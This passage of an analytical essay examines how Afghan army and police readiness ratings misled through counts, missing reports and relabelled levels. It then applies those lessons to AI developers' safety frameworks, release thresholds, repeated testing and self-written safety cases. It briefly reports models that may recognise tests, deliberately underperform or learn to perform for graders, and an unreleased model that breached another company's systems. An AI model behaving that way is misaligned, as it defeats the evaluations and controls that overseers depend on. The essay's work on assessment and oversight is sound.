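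The leader of a police mentor team in Kunduz Province complained to SIGAR that the form's rating implied much more competence than the team was trying to report: "If your numbers are good, the form will spit out a high CM rating." Commanders were allowed to lower the form's rating, but doing so meant overruling a calculation with their own opinion, and the audit does not report how often they did.

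In March 2010, the auditors visited Bati Kot, a top-rated police district with ten vehicles but only three capable drivers. The rating counted the vehicles but not the drivers, so it didn't reflect that only three vehicles could go out at once. In Chaparhar, another top-rated district, mentors reported that poor control of fuel was the biggest obstacle to sending out patrols. In reports from around the country the previous year, mentors had described police officials skimming fuel and selling supplies.

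At a hearing in July 2012, the defense analyst Anthony Cordesman said that ratings based on such counts had always "grossly exaggerated" what American and foreign forces could do. The hearing record, the House Armed Services Committee's *Afghan National Security Forces and Security Lead Transition* (2012), includes no figures from him to support "always". The 2010 audit contains some evidence against it, since mentors said that certain units had fought well without all their supplies, and a count of equipment would have underrated those units.

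Army ratings depended less on counts, which made up half of the factors, and mentors sent in their reports as essays, spreadsheets or slides. This freedom made the ratings hard to interpret. Of 35 army units with an overall CM1 in March 2010, six had the worst grade for equipment on hand, meaning they had less than half of what they were supposed to have. Under the American rule that the lowest area sets the overall grade, all six would have started at C-4. A reader could not tell from the rating whether the mentors knew these units could fight anyway or were too generous.

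Hull's advice to tie ratings to records therefore works only if the records describe something that matters. SIGAR recommended counting the soldiers present, giving more weight to the mentors' judgment, and requiring written comments to support that judgment. A reader could then compare the mentors' opinion with a relevant number.

### Three definitions in six weeks

On November 30, 2009, the coalition headquarters issued an order under which an army unit qualified as CM1 if it could plan and carry out operations with coalition help only in air support, medical evacuation, and artillery or mortar fire. The order also required mentors to use a checklist that defined CM1 differently, as the ability to do the unit's main missions, with capability above 85 percent. On January 10, 2010, a report from the western region used a third definition, which required a unit to be fully capable of independent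 operations.

A battalion that fought well but depended on American helicopters to evacuate its wounded would have been CM1 under the order but not under the western definition. If two regions each reported five CM1 battalions, a reader in Washington could not have known whether those battalions had met the same standard. SIGAR found that CM1 units were generally better than CM2 units, so the ratings carried some information. But army units with the same rating in different parts of the country differed noticeably in what they could do.

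The new checklist was also a poor fit for the army because it had been written for the police. The version that headquarters ordered army mentors to use still included a question about whether the unit followed Afghan criminal procedure. Mentors often did not know what a question meant. Nobody had evaluated the checklist's internal consistency since it was introduced in 2005.

Mentors could skip questions they could not answer, and the form still produced a rating even if many were left blank. The summaries did not show that answers were missing.

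Many answers were missing because mentors had seen too little of the unit. One team in Kabul had to take on a troubled army battalion as well as its police districts, so it sometimes telephoned the districts instead of visiting, but it kept submitting ratings for them. Joseph Felter, a retired Army colonel who had led a counterinsurgency advisory team in Afghanistan, told the 2012 hearing that mentors' reports could be quite accurate if the mentors spent a lot of time with a unit, and much less accurate if they did not. For the police, he proposed adding complaint hotlines and surveys of residents, who would at least know whether the police ever came.

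### How long a top rating lasted

The coalition wanted Afghan forces that could sustain themselves, so units that reached CM1, the top rating, needed to stay at that level. SIGAR compared monthly ratings from February 2009 through January 2010 and found that 20 of the 51 army units that had reached CM1 (39 percent) fell at least one level, as did 22 of the 31 top-rated police districts (71 percent). By the end of the period, 11 of the 20 army units had regained CM1, but only 4 of the 22 police districts had.

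A unit's grade could fall even if the earlier grade had been accurate. Police districts lost trained officers through resignations and transfers, and often replaced them with untrained recruits. Some districts also lost their mentors. A stricter new mentor could also have lowered a grade even if the unit had not changed. Independent teams checked army units, but not police units, before they could be rated CM1, which may partly explain the difference between the army and the police.

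Still, the figures show how little a CM1 said about the future. About 38 percent of all army units fell at least one level during the year, so top-rated units were about as likely to slip as the army in general. (The lowest-rated units had no further to fall, which pulls the overall figure down.)

Waza Zadran, a police district near the Pakistani border, shows how fast this could happen. It had reached the top level, and in April 2009 it was still due to graduate from its training program. In July, mentors reported that 6 of its 53 authorized police officers were in place. They blamed powerful local enemies and disappointment over pay. By February 2010, the district was at CM4. Danger and a shortage of people had kept the mentors from visiting for months, and they could offer only a few comments over the radio. With so little contact, they could not have said with much confidence when the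 district began to decline.

Mentors often sent no report. In December 2009, 32 of 72 police reports were missing, and over the six months from September, 130 of 566 (23 percent) were missing. Headquarters filled the gaps with the last available rating, sometimes for as long as four months, without marking it as old. Officials had noticed that the police data looked too consistent from month to month, but they lacked the staff to investigate. Headquarters did not have the reports behind its army summaries, and when the auditors asked for them, it failed to collect a full set from the regions.

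The Department of Defense handled some missing ratings differently. In reports to Congress before April 2010, it gave figures for as many as 559 police units, although mentors and partners were assessing only 229 in March 2010. It gave a CM4 rating to units that had received training or equipment but had not been assessed. This made the police look worse than the evidence justified, but if such a unit's first assessment was CM3, it would have appeared to improve. Counting a missing result as a failure is a good rule for deciding whether to rely on a unit, but it can make a trend show progress that didn't happen. SIGAR recommended a separate "not assessed" category for this reason.

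### Baghlan-e Jadid

By March 2010, only one police district, Baghlan-e Jadid in the northern province of Baghlan, had completed the process that was supposed to end in independence. It reached CM1 in August 2008, held that rating for nine months, and graduated in June 2009. Graduation meant that the police could manage on their own, so the coalition withdrew all their mentors and stopped assessing them.

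Headquarters still listed the district as CM1 in its March 2010 report, although nobody had directly assessed the police there since graduation. When the SIGAR team asked in February to visit, American mentors in the region refused because the district was not secure. Officials at the coalition headquarters called it "overrun with insurgents", and one of them believed the police force had "withered away to the point that it barely functions". Another American official in the north said most of its officers had no uniforms and most had not received basic training.

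The auditors never reached the district to check these opinions, and it is unclear whether the police had deserved their rating in 2008. But the officials who doubted the CM1 rating worked for the coalition that was publishing it, and they agreed with SIGAR that listing unmonitored districts alongside monitored ones was misleading.

Because the top rating ended inspections, Baghlan-e Jadid could stay at CM1 indefinitely, whereas a CM3 district with active mentors might have dropped to CM4 the following month. The coalition had some warning of this, because two other districts had reached the stage just before graduation and then got worse after their original mentors left.

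### Why a unit might not want CM1

Mentors brought protection, supplies, money and prestige. When an army unit reached CM1, the coalition moved its mentors to weaker units and left it with only minimal support. A police district that held CM1 through a monitoring period was supposed to lose its mentors altogether. The teams that checked army units reported that the Afghans took CM1 to mean "you're on your own". The teams themselves thought that newly promoted units usually still had weaknesses that a smaller mentor team was not equipped to fix.

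Afghan units therefore had a reason to look worse than they were, while the coalition had a reason to see them as better than they were. These biases were unlikely to offset each other, because the Afghans did not fill in the form. A commander who wanted to keep the mentors could influence the rating only indirectly, for example by putting off improvements, which would have left the unit weaker without making its rating more accurate.

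The supply system made independence even less attractive. At all 18 units that SIGAR's auditors visited, mentors or partners called logistics a severe problem. One police mentor in the north asked why the Afghans would want the coalition to leave when it was the source of all repairs. The coalition headquarters accepted, at least in part, all ten recommendations that SIGAR's audit made to it, including one to reward units that reached the top level.

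### New labels for the same units

The headquarters had already decided to replace the ratings. In April 2010, it introduced the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool. Each quarter, advisors were to use figures supplied by the Afghan unit, together with their own judgment, to give it an overall rating and 14 ratings for areas such as leadership and logistics. The new system included a "not assessed" category and asked about morale. But the names of its levels soon began to change:

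| Level | April 2010 | July 2010 | October 2010 | August 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Effective with advisors | Independent | Independent | Independent with advisors |
| Second | Effective with assistance | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors | Effective with advisors |
| Third | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Effective with assistance | Effective with assistance | Effective with partners |
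| Fourth | Barely effective | Dependent on coalition forces for success | Developing | Developing with partners |
| Lowest | Ineffective | Ineffective | Established | Established |

A fourth revision, in September 2010, changed only the colors. "Effective with advisors" was the best rating in April 2010 and the second-best in July, so anyone who tracked units by label would have misread the ratings within three months. In October, the label for the lowest level changed from "ineffective" to "established", a more positive-sounding term. SIGAR concluded in 2023 that the military had used its rating systems to "create the illusion of progress".

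That reading is harsher than the earlier evidence supports. Officials had told SIGAR that they changed the levels because ratings had become artificially inflated and raters did not understand the differences between them. The auditors compared the written standards and found that those for the overall rating had stayed mostly the same under the different names. Among the standards for the 14 areas, some had loosened and others had tightened. An army unit once needed more than 85 percent of its critical equipment to be rated "effective with advisors" for equipment, and later needed only 75 percent. A police unit could at first earn the third level for training if a little over 33 percent of its members had completed basic training, and later needed 50 percent.

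The top overall rating became easier to reach when it changed from "independent" to "independent with advisors." In their testimony *Afghanistan Security* (2012), GAO directors Johnson and Pickup explained that an "independent" unit had to do its full range of missions without coalition forces, while a unit rated "independent with advisors" could call for them when necessary. The minimum for people and equipment also fell from 85 to 75 percent. No army unit held the top rating when GAO reported on the Afghan army in January 2011, but 15 of 219 did in the Pentagon's April 2012 report. The Pentagon acknowledged that the increase was partly due to the new definition and the removal of some requirements for checking units.

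An unnamed defense official quoted in The Express Tribune called the new standards "more realistic, but not less rigorous". They may well have been more realistic, since the coalition still planned to provide advisors. But the staffing requirement was less rigorous, because a unit with 80 percent of its people would have failed the old one and passed the new one. If advisors had rated every unit on both scales for one quarter, readers could have distinguished the units that improved from those whose ratings rose only because the definition had changed.

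GAO nevertheless considered the ratings reliable enough for broad statements about Afghan capability. It is reasonable to use them to say that the army had improved, but using them to decide which battalion could hold a valley alone would be much riskier.

### Fewer raters, then no public ratings

As foreign troops left, advisors assessed fewer units. The figures in SIGAR's 2014 audit show how this could distort the results:

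| | Early 2012 | Mid-2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Army units with the top rating | 20 | 93 |
| Army units assessed | 200 | 195 |
| Army units not assessed | 4 | 121 |
| Police units with the top rating | 65 | 64 |
| Police units assessed | 342 | 116 |
| Police units not assessed | 24 | 401 |

The police had one fewer top-rated unit in 2013 than in 2012. But the share of assessed units with the top rating rose from 19 percent to 55 percent, because most of the lower-rated units were no longer assessed. A briefing slide that left out the "not assessed" column would have shown a large improvement.

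The army's increase is harder to dismiss because advisors assessed almost as many units as before, and the number with the top rating more than quadrupled. Some of the improvement was probably real, but the totals do not show whether advisors were still rating the same units.

Officials replaced the tool in July 2013 because senior leaders found it hard to read, inconsistent and not useful. Lieutenant General Mark Milley, replying for the American command, objected that the audit concentrated on a report no longer in use and that commanders had never relied on that report alone, since they also used battlefield reports and commanders' updates. That is a fair point about decisions made inside the headquarters, but outsiders mostly had only the published ratings.

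The next system rated brigades and regions every month and gave more weight to whether units could use what they had in combat. In 2014, the coalition decided to classify its assessments, so the public could no longer follow them. Another system began in January 2015 and covered only the headquarters of army corps and police zones. The military said that this was not an evaluation of the whole force. The new system corrected one old fault by requiring three months in a row as "fully capable" before a unit could reach the top level, "sustainable". But by then the coalition was no longer systematically rating the battalions and districts where most of the fighting took place.

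### The collapse of 2021

The Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021 as the United States completed its withdrawal, and the Taliban took over the country. The collapse was a poor test of the ratings because the Capability Milestone system had ended 11 years earlier, and the later ratings that might have covered the same units were secret.

The units also lost help that their ratings had depended on. A battalion could be correctly rated "independent with advisors" in 2013 and still fail in 2021 without advisors, American airstrikes or the foreign contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft. The United States carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 and cut them back after signing an agreement with the Taliban in 2020.

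SIGAR identified 14 causes of the collapse, six short-term and eight long-term, and poor oversight and assessment was only one of them. The decision to withdraw destroyed the morale of soldiers who had depended on American protection, and President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists. Corruption had weakened the forces for years. The Pentagon disputed some of the conclusions. It had also denied SIGAR access to its staff during the inquiry, so the account relies on former officials and others who agreed to talk.

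Felter told the 2012 hearing that the biggest threat to the Afghan forces might be a lack of internal cohesion rather than capability, and counting rifles or certificates could not have measured cohesion. According to SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025), the collapse exposed a fragility that years of confident claims about progress had concealed. If the ratings did harm, they probably did it before the collapse, by making it harder for Congress and the public to see which forces still depended on foreign help. Better ratings might not have changed the outcome, because the timetable for leaving was largely political.

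### The same faults in a release decision

A rating form for AI models could go wrong in the same ways. A developer might report that its staff spent 2,000 hours attacking a model's safeguards and that three filters screen its answers. Like the number of vehicles in Bati Kot, these totals are only quantities. They would be the same even if the staff tested only in English and the filters failed in other languages.

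Missing results can raise a score, just as good results can. Suppose a developer plans 20 safety tests, runs 14 and passes 13. It could report a pass rate of 93 percent, although it has shown that the model passes only 65 percent of the planned tests. Publishing both figures would require no further testing.

Baghlan-e Jadid is a warning against ending all monitoring after a favorable verdict. A developer that judges a model to be low-risk may sensibly move its monitoring staff to a more dangerous one. But if it stops monitoring the first model altogether, it will have no way of finding out that the verdict was wrong. Checking a small random sample of conversations, or repeating a test every few months, would give it a chance to find out.

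The conditions attached to a rating are also easy to lose as it is passed along. Officials described CM1 battalions that still needed coalition aircraft as capable of independent operations. A developer might likewise conclude in a safety case that a model is safe as long as two filters are running and the developer can suspend suspicious accounts. An executive who hears only that the model is safe might switch off one of the filters to save money, without realizing that the conclusion depended on it.

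## How release thresholds for AI models are set, tested and changed

The coalition in Afghanistan redefined its top rating several times, and readers who followed only the labels could not tell. AI developers also rewrite the rules they use to judge their own models. Google released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

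### One risk, three thresholds

All three frameworks cover the danger that AI will speed up AI research. If models do most of the work of building their successors, new dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has tests or safeguards ready for them.

Anthropic treats its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year triples both computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms, the combined gain is ninefold. A year at double pace would then produce an 81-fold gain (nine times nine).

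OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. If AI tripled the pace of progress, a company could be past Anthropic's threshold without showing that sign.

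Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. An outside critic's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that Google has merged AI research with misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* concluded that AI was automating some parts of the company's AI research but not significantly speeding up the whole process.

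| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace the research staff, or progress doubles because of AI | High: an engineer's help for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Critical levels for loss of control, a category that includes AI research |
| Evidence | Actual and expected pace of progress, plus tests chosen at the time | Capability tests, with few details in the framework | Early-warning tests, then an overall assessment |
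| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | Google, internally |
| When it judges again | Every 3–6 months, sooner for a much riskier model | When a model or its use changes substantially | In reports on particular models |

Nothing in this table works like the Army's rule that a unit with 90 percent of its required people earns a P-1. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Another critic's post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI's framework does not discuss the details of its capability tests either. The companies' staff therefore choose the test, run it, and decide what the score means.

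The people who judge the results can also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### How Anthropic's answer changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it wanted.

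On July 8, Anthropic revised the threshold to specify that it is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up progress but something else slows it down, leaving the overall pace flat. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI, and AI brought it back to normal, the threshold would not count as crossed even though AI had doubled the pace. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a flat trend may well stay flat. That argument is sensible, though the revision also makes the threshold harder to reach.

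Anthropic's next major assessment, its *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied a private version of the report and other unpublished Anthropic data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

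By then, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which meant telling investors about its risks. Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing, reports that the October 26 version of its prospectus did not mention that the threshold was close, but a version filed on November 2 warned that the company might meet it "imminently" and might rewrite the policy. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it had happened.

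On November 9, Anthropic published a system card that put its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based the statement to investors on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Zinner notes that both judgments can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's research as a whole.

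Hull describes an optimistic commander who gets a better readiness grade by counting 50 privates who have not yet arrived. Anthropic, by contrast, got a worse grade because it counted models it had not finished. Including forecasts in an assessment is good practice when they can only add precautions.

Still, an outside reader in the autumn of 2026 would have had trouble telling where the company stood relative to this threshold. Its policy requires an outside review when a report on a model that has crossed the threshold leaves out important information. The November decision was based on future models, so it is debatable whether any existing model triggers that requirement. The Afghan ratings had a similar problem when officials used the same label for a unit that could fight alone and one that still needed foreign aircraft.

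### Changes that loosened the rules, and changes that tightened them

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for a full round of tests every three months. A year later, the company extended the interval to six months because the short deadline had made staff favor frequent tests over thorough ones. It also removed a rule that its tests should leave a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective computing, arguing that nobody knew how to predict abilities that precisely.

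Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully met the old rules. Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, and other tests omitted basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Such omissions make a model look safer than it is, though Anthropic thought the effect was probably small.

The same revision replaced a fixed list of tests with a requirement that staff argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This was stricter in one way, because staff could no longer rely on a list that missed a new danger, but it left outsiders without a list to check.

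In May 2025, the month Anthropic turned on its stricter safeguards, it also excluded all sophisticated insiders from the people those safeguards had to stop. The previous text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under a state's control. Anthropic said the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by an employee. That may be correct, but the company narrowed the requirement just as it had to start meeting it.

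The largest change came in February 2026, with the third version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces this commitment to the first version, in which the company promised to pause if it could not provide adequate protections. The third version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if its rivals don't.

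In return, Anthropic must now publish its Risk Reports and publicly grade itself against the goals in its roadmap. These duties make its actions easier to see, but they are no substitute for a promise to stop.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also moved in both directions. It cut the number of risk levels from four to two and stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, and the company argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi found this unconvincing. The old Critical level had described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, and Zvi doubted that society could cope with such a model without the developer's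 help.

OpenAI has since returned to persuasion, a risk it had dropped from its voluntary rules. In May 2026, it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show regulators how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation in its contents, beside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

The 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave more attention to models that might act against OpenAI while its own staff were using them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considered this much better than the previous version. It objected, however, that the framework did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model at the Critical level.

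That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the possible problem 25 days before confirming it, unlike a military unit that waits overnight to log a broken truck.

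Google's most recent documented change added a warning stage. In April 2026, its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind (2025), announced "tracked" levels in certain risk areas. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as tiers below the critical ones and reports higher security for three types of dangerous ability. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes both steps but calls the new governance section thin and says the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment.

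In these revisions, developers have covered more risks and added warning levels and public reports, but they have also tended to replace fixed numbers with judgment, and Anthropic has withdrawn its firmest promise. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes and the reasons for them, so readers can at least challenge its reasoning.

### How outsiders scored 12 frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the written policies of 12 companies. They based 65 criteria on practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and weighted some more heavily than others. They scored every company on every criterion and gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

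Anthropic came first with 34 percent, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best practice that any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
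| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries, such as appointing a risk officer, without a scientific breakthrough. The lower ceiling for analysis fits with Anthropic's difficulty in saying when its models had crossed a threshold, partly because the methods for doing so do not exist yet.

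Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" that companies gave no way to measure. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers nobody had thought of, and many avoided firm commitments by using phrases such as "may consider". Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. They argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment when a company keeps no log of its changes.

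These figures grade companies' documents, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly, and a careless one could raise its score just by improving what it has written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not do what they have written, that the scores reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that scoring takes subjective judgment. The criteria come from an earlier paper that shares at least one author with this one, not from a standard the companies had agreed to. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks.

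Vague commitments also reduce a developer's legal risk. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to test every 90 days has clearly broken its promise if it has not tested by day 91, so it takes much more risk than one that promises to test "as appropriate."

### Whether a test score predicts real work

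A precise threshold would still be of little use if its test measured the wrong thing. Suppose two models get equal scores on a set of standardized tests, called benchmarks. A developer's staff then give both models 20 tasks from their own work and grade the results by hand. One model does 16 of the tasks well and the other only 10.

A developer that relied on the benchmarks alone would have treated the two models as equivalent. Using a model as the grader would save staff time, but it could also hide the difference, because models can favor their own output.

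Tasks like these measure usefulness rather than danger, but thresholds for AI research depend on this kind of usefulness. A developer that relied on benchmarks to apply those thresholds could raise a false alarm if the model was worse at real research than at the benchmarks, or release the model with too few safeguards if the benchmarks missed something it did well.

Training can also make a test less informative. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. A model may therefore learn to give answers that score well even when its users or developers want something else.

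A driving student who learns that the examiner cares about mirrors might make a show of checking them and earn higher marks, but may be no safer when driving alone. If a model had learned to perform for its tests in the same way, its developer would need evidence from outside those tests.

Safety training might reduce this tendency, but further reinforcement learning might strengthen it, so a test that worked on an early version of a model may not work as well on the finished one. Anthropic's August risk report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on models that deliberately underperform.

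### Illustration: one bad score among four

Even with perfect tests, the result depends on how the developer combines the scores. Suppose a model gets 95 out of 100 for refusing to help with biological weapons, 92 for chemical weapons, 90 for hacking, and 40 for not sabotaging its developer's work. If the developer averages the scores and sets the pass mark at 75, the model passes with about 79 despite its low score on sabotage.

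A model that scores 40 on one test fails if every score must reach 75, which is how the Army treats a unit with one bad area. This rule makes more sense here than averaging the scores, because refusing to discuss anthrax does nothing to prevent sabotage. The average is also easy to inflate. If the developer adds six easy tests and the model scores 95 on each, the average rises to about 89, but the lowest score is still 40.

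A written assessment can hide the same problem if reviewers let three reassuring findings outweigh one alarming one. Publishing the separate scores would let readers see the alarming result.

A weakness of the lowest-score rule is that every extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If a safe model has a 5 percent chance of failing any one test by bad luck, it has a 19 percent chance of failing at least one of four. With 12 tests, the chance is 46 percent, so a developer that followed the rule mechanically would hold back almost half of its safe models. Its staff would then have a good reason to drop some tests.

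### Illustration: five tries at the same test

Suppose that a test wrongly passes an unsafe model 10 percent of the time. Each time the model fails, the staff make a small change that does not fix the problem and test it again, stopping as soon as it passes. If the tests are independent, the model has a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of failing five tests in a row, and therefore a 41 percent chance of passing within five tests.

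A reader who saw only the final result would think the chance of error was 10 percent. Nobody would have falsified anything, and the staff might sincerely believe that the last change had worked. A log of every test run is valuable because it also shows the earlier results.

The developer could instead decide in advance to run the test five times and count all the results. The table again uses an assumed 5 percent chance that a safe model fails any one run.

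| Rule | Unsafe model gets through | Safe model is held back |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 10% | 5% |
| Up to five runs, stopping at the first pass | 41% | Almost never |
| Five runs, at least four passes needed | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| Five runs, five passes needed | 0.001% | 23% |

Requiring a model to pass all five runs lets very few unsafe models through but holds back nearly a quarter of the safe ones. Requiring four passes out of five releases fewer unsafe models and holds back fewer safe ones than a single run does, but it takes four more runs.

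Real tests would gain less than this, because repeated runs are rarely independent. If a test misses a danger because nobody thought of the right prompt, it will probably miss it all five times. In the extreme case, where every run gives the same result, all four rules let through 10 percent of unsafe models and hold back 5 percent of safe ones. Five teams, each using a different method, would come closer to the figures in the table than one team running the same test five times.

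### What stricter rules cost

If a careful test takes two weeks, running it five times in a row takes ten weeks. A developer can do the runs side by side, but then needs five times the staff and equipment at once. Anthropic's trouble with its three-month deadline shows that a stricter schedule can make the evidence worse, because people hurry.

Safeguards continue to cost money after testing ends. When OpenAI strengthened its monitoring in August 2026, the new system added about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter measures to early evidence about Astra and an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reports that another unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging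 Face's systems.

A false alarm also hurts people outside the company. A model that can find security flaws helps people who repair software as well as those who attack it, so holding back a safe one leaves some flaws open for longer. With an ordinary model, users might lose a few weeks of better coding help. Releasing a dangerous model could be far worse and impossible to undo, particularly if thieves copied it or the developer let anyone download it.

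For that reason, a developer should have options besides release and rejection when a model fails a test. It could have different people run a second test, or release the model to a few trusted users while staff investigate. If the developer then decides the failure was a false alarm, it should keep the original score on record.

Anthropic has accepted a much longer delay. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause came 20 days after the company told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research.

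## Safety cases written by the party that wants approval

Developers usually write the safety cases for their own models. Other industries have used safety cases for decades, so there is a record of how they go wrong when the people writing them expect to conclude that the system is safe.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Whoever writes a safety case should split the main claim into smaller ones, attach evidence to each, and explain why the evidence supports the claim, a step that is easy to leave out.

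Suppose a developer claims that its model, offered through a website, will not help anyone make a biological weapon. It supports this partly by claiming that a filter blocks dangerous requests, and its evidence is a test in which the filter blocked 980 out of 1,000. The developer still needs a reason to think those 1,000 requests resemble what a real attacker would send.

A defeater is a reason why the argument may fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a user getting a dangerous answer past the filter last week. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the possibility that the engineers who built the filter had seen the 1,000 requests beforehand. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim may not follow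 even if the evidence is sound. For example, the filter may block 98 percent of single requests, but an attacker could spread one question over 20 harmless-looking messages.

According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), whoever writes a safety case must either refute each defeater or accept it as a remaining doubt. Until then, the case is incomplete and does not support its main claim.

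### Why an author may not look for defeaters

Regulators deliberately made the people who run a dangerous system responsible for its safety case. In 1988, an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry, described a safety case as a way for the operator to show itself that its activities are safe. The operator knows the platform better than a government inspector does, and regulators who write detailed rules after each accident can't keep up with new technology.

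When the party that wants approval writes the safety case, the weakness is confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), call it a natural concern because the author's job is to build a case in favor of the system. Good outside reviewers can guard against it, but they usually get involved only now and then, mostly near the end.

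Workload also gives the author a reason to favor evidence that the model is safe. An engineer who spends a week confirming that a filter works has a finished page, while one who spends the week finding a way around it has created a month of work for colleagues and perhaps a delay for the company. Even if both are honest, the safety case may end up with much more support than doubt.

Writing the safety case late adds to the problem. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, repeats a warning from Tim Kelly of the University of York about the "apologetic safety case", which is written after the design is final. By then, fixing a serious flaw would require an expensive redesign, so the author explains why the flaw is acceptable. An AI developer that starts its safety case after training a model is in a similar position, although adding a filter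 or restricting access costs less than moving a fuel pipe in an aircraft.

Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to search systematically for defeaters and record them. They also describe a counter-case, a second safety case arguing that the main claim is false. But an author can game a list of defeaters too, for instance by filling it with weak objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends that authors give their reasons whenever they dismiss an objection, so that a reviewer can check those reasons.

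### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry into the broader causes, and the British government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

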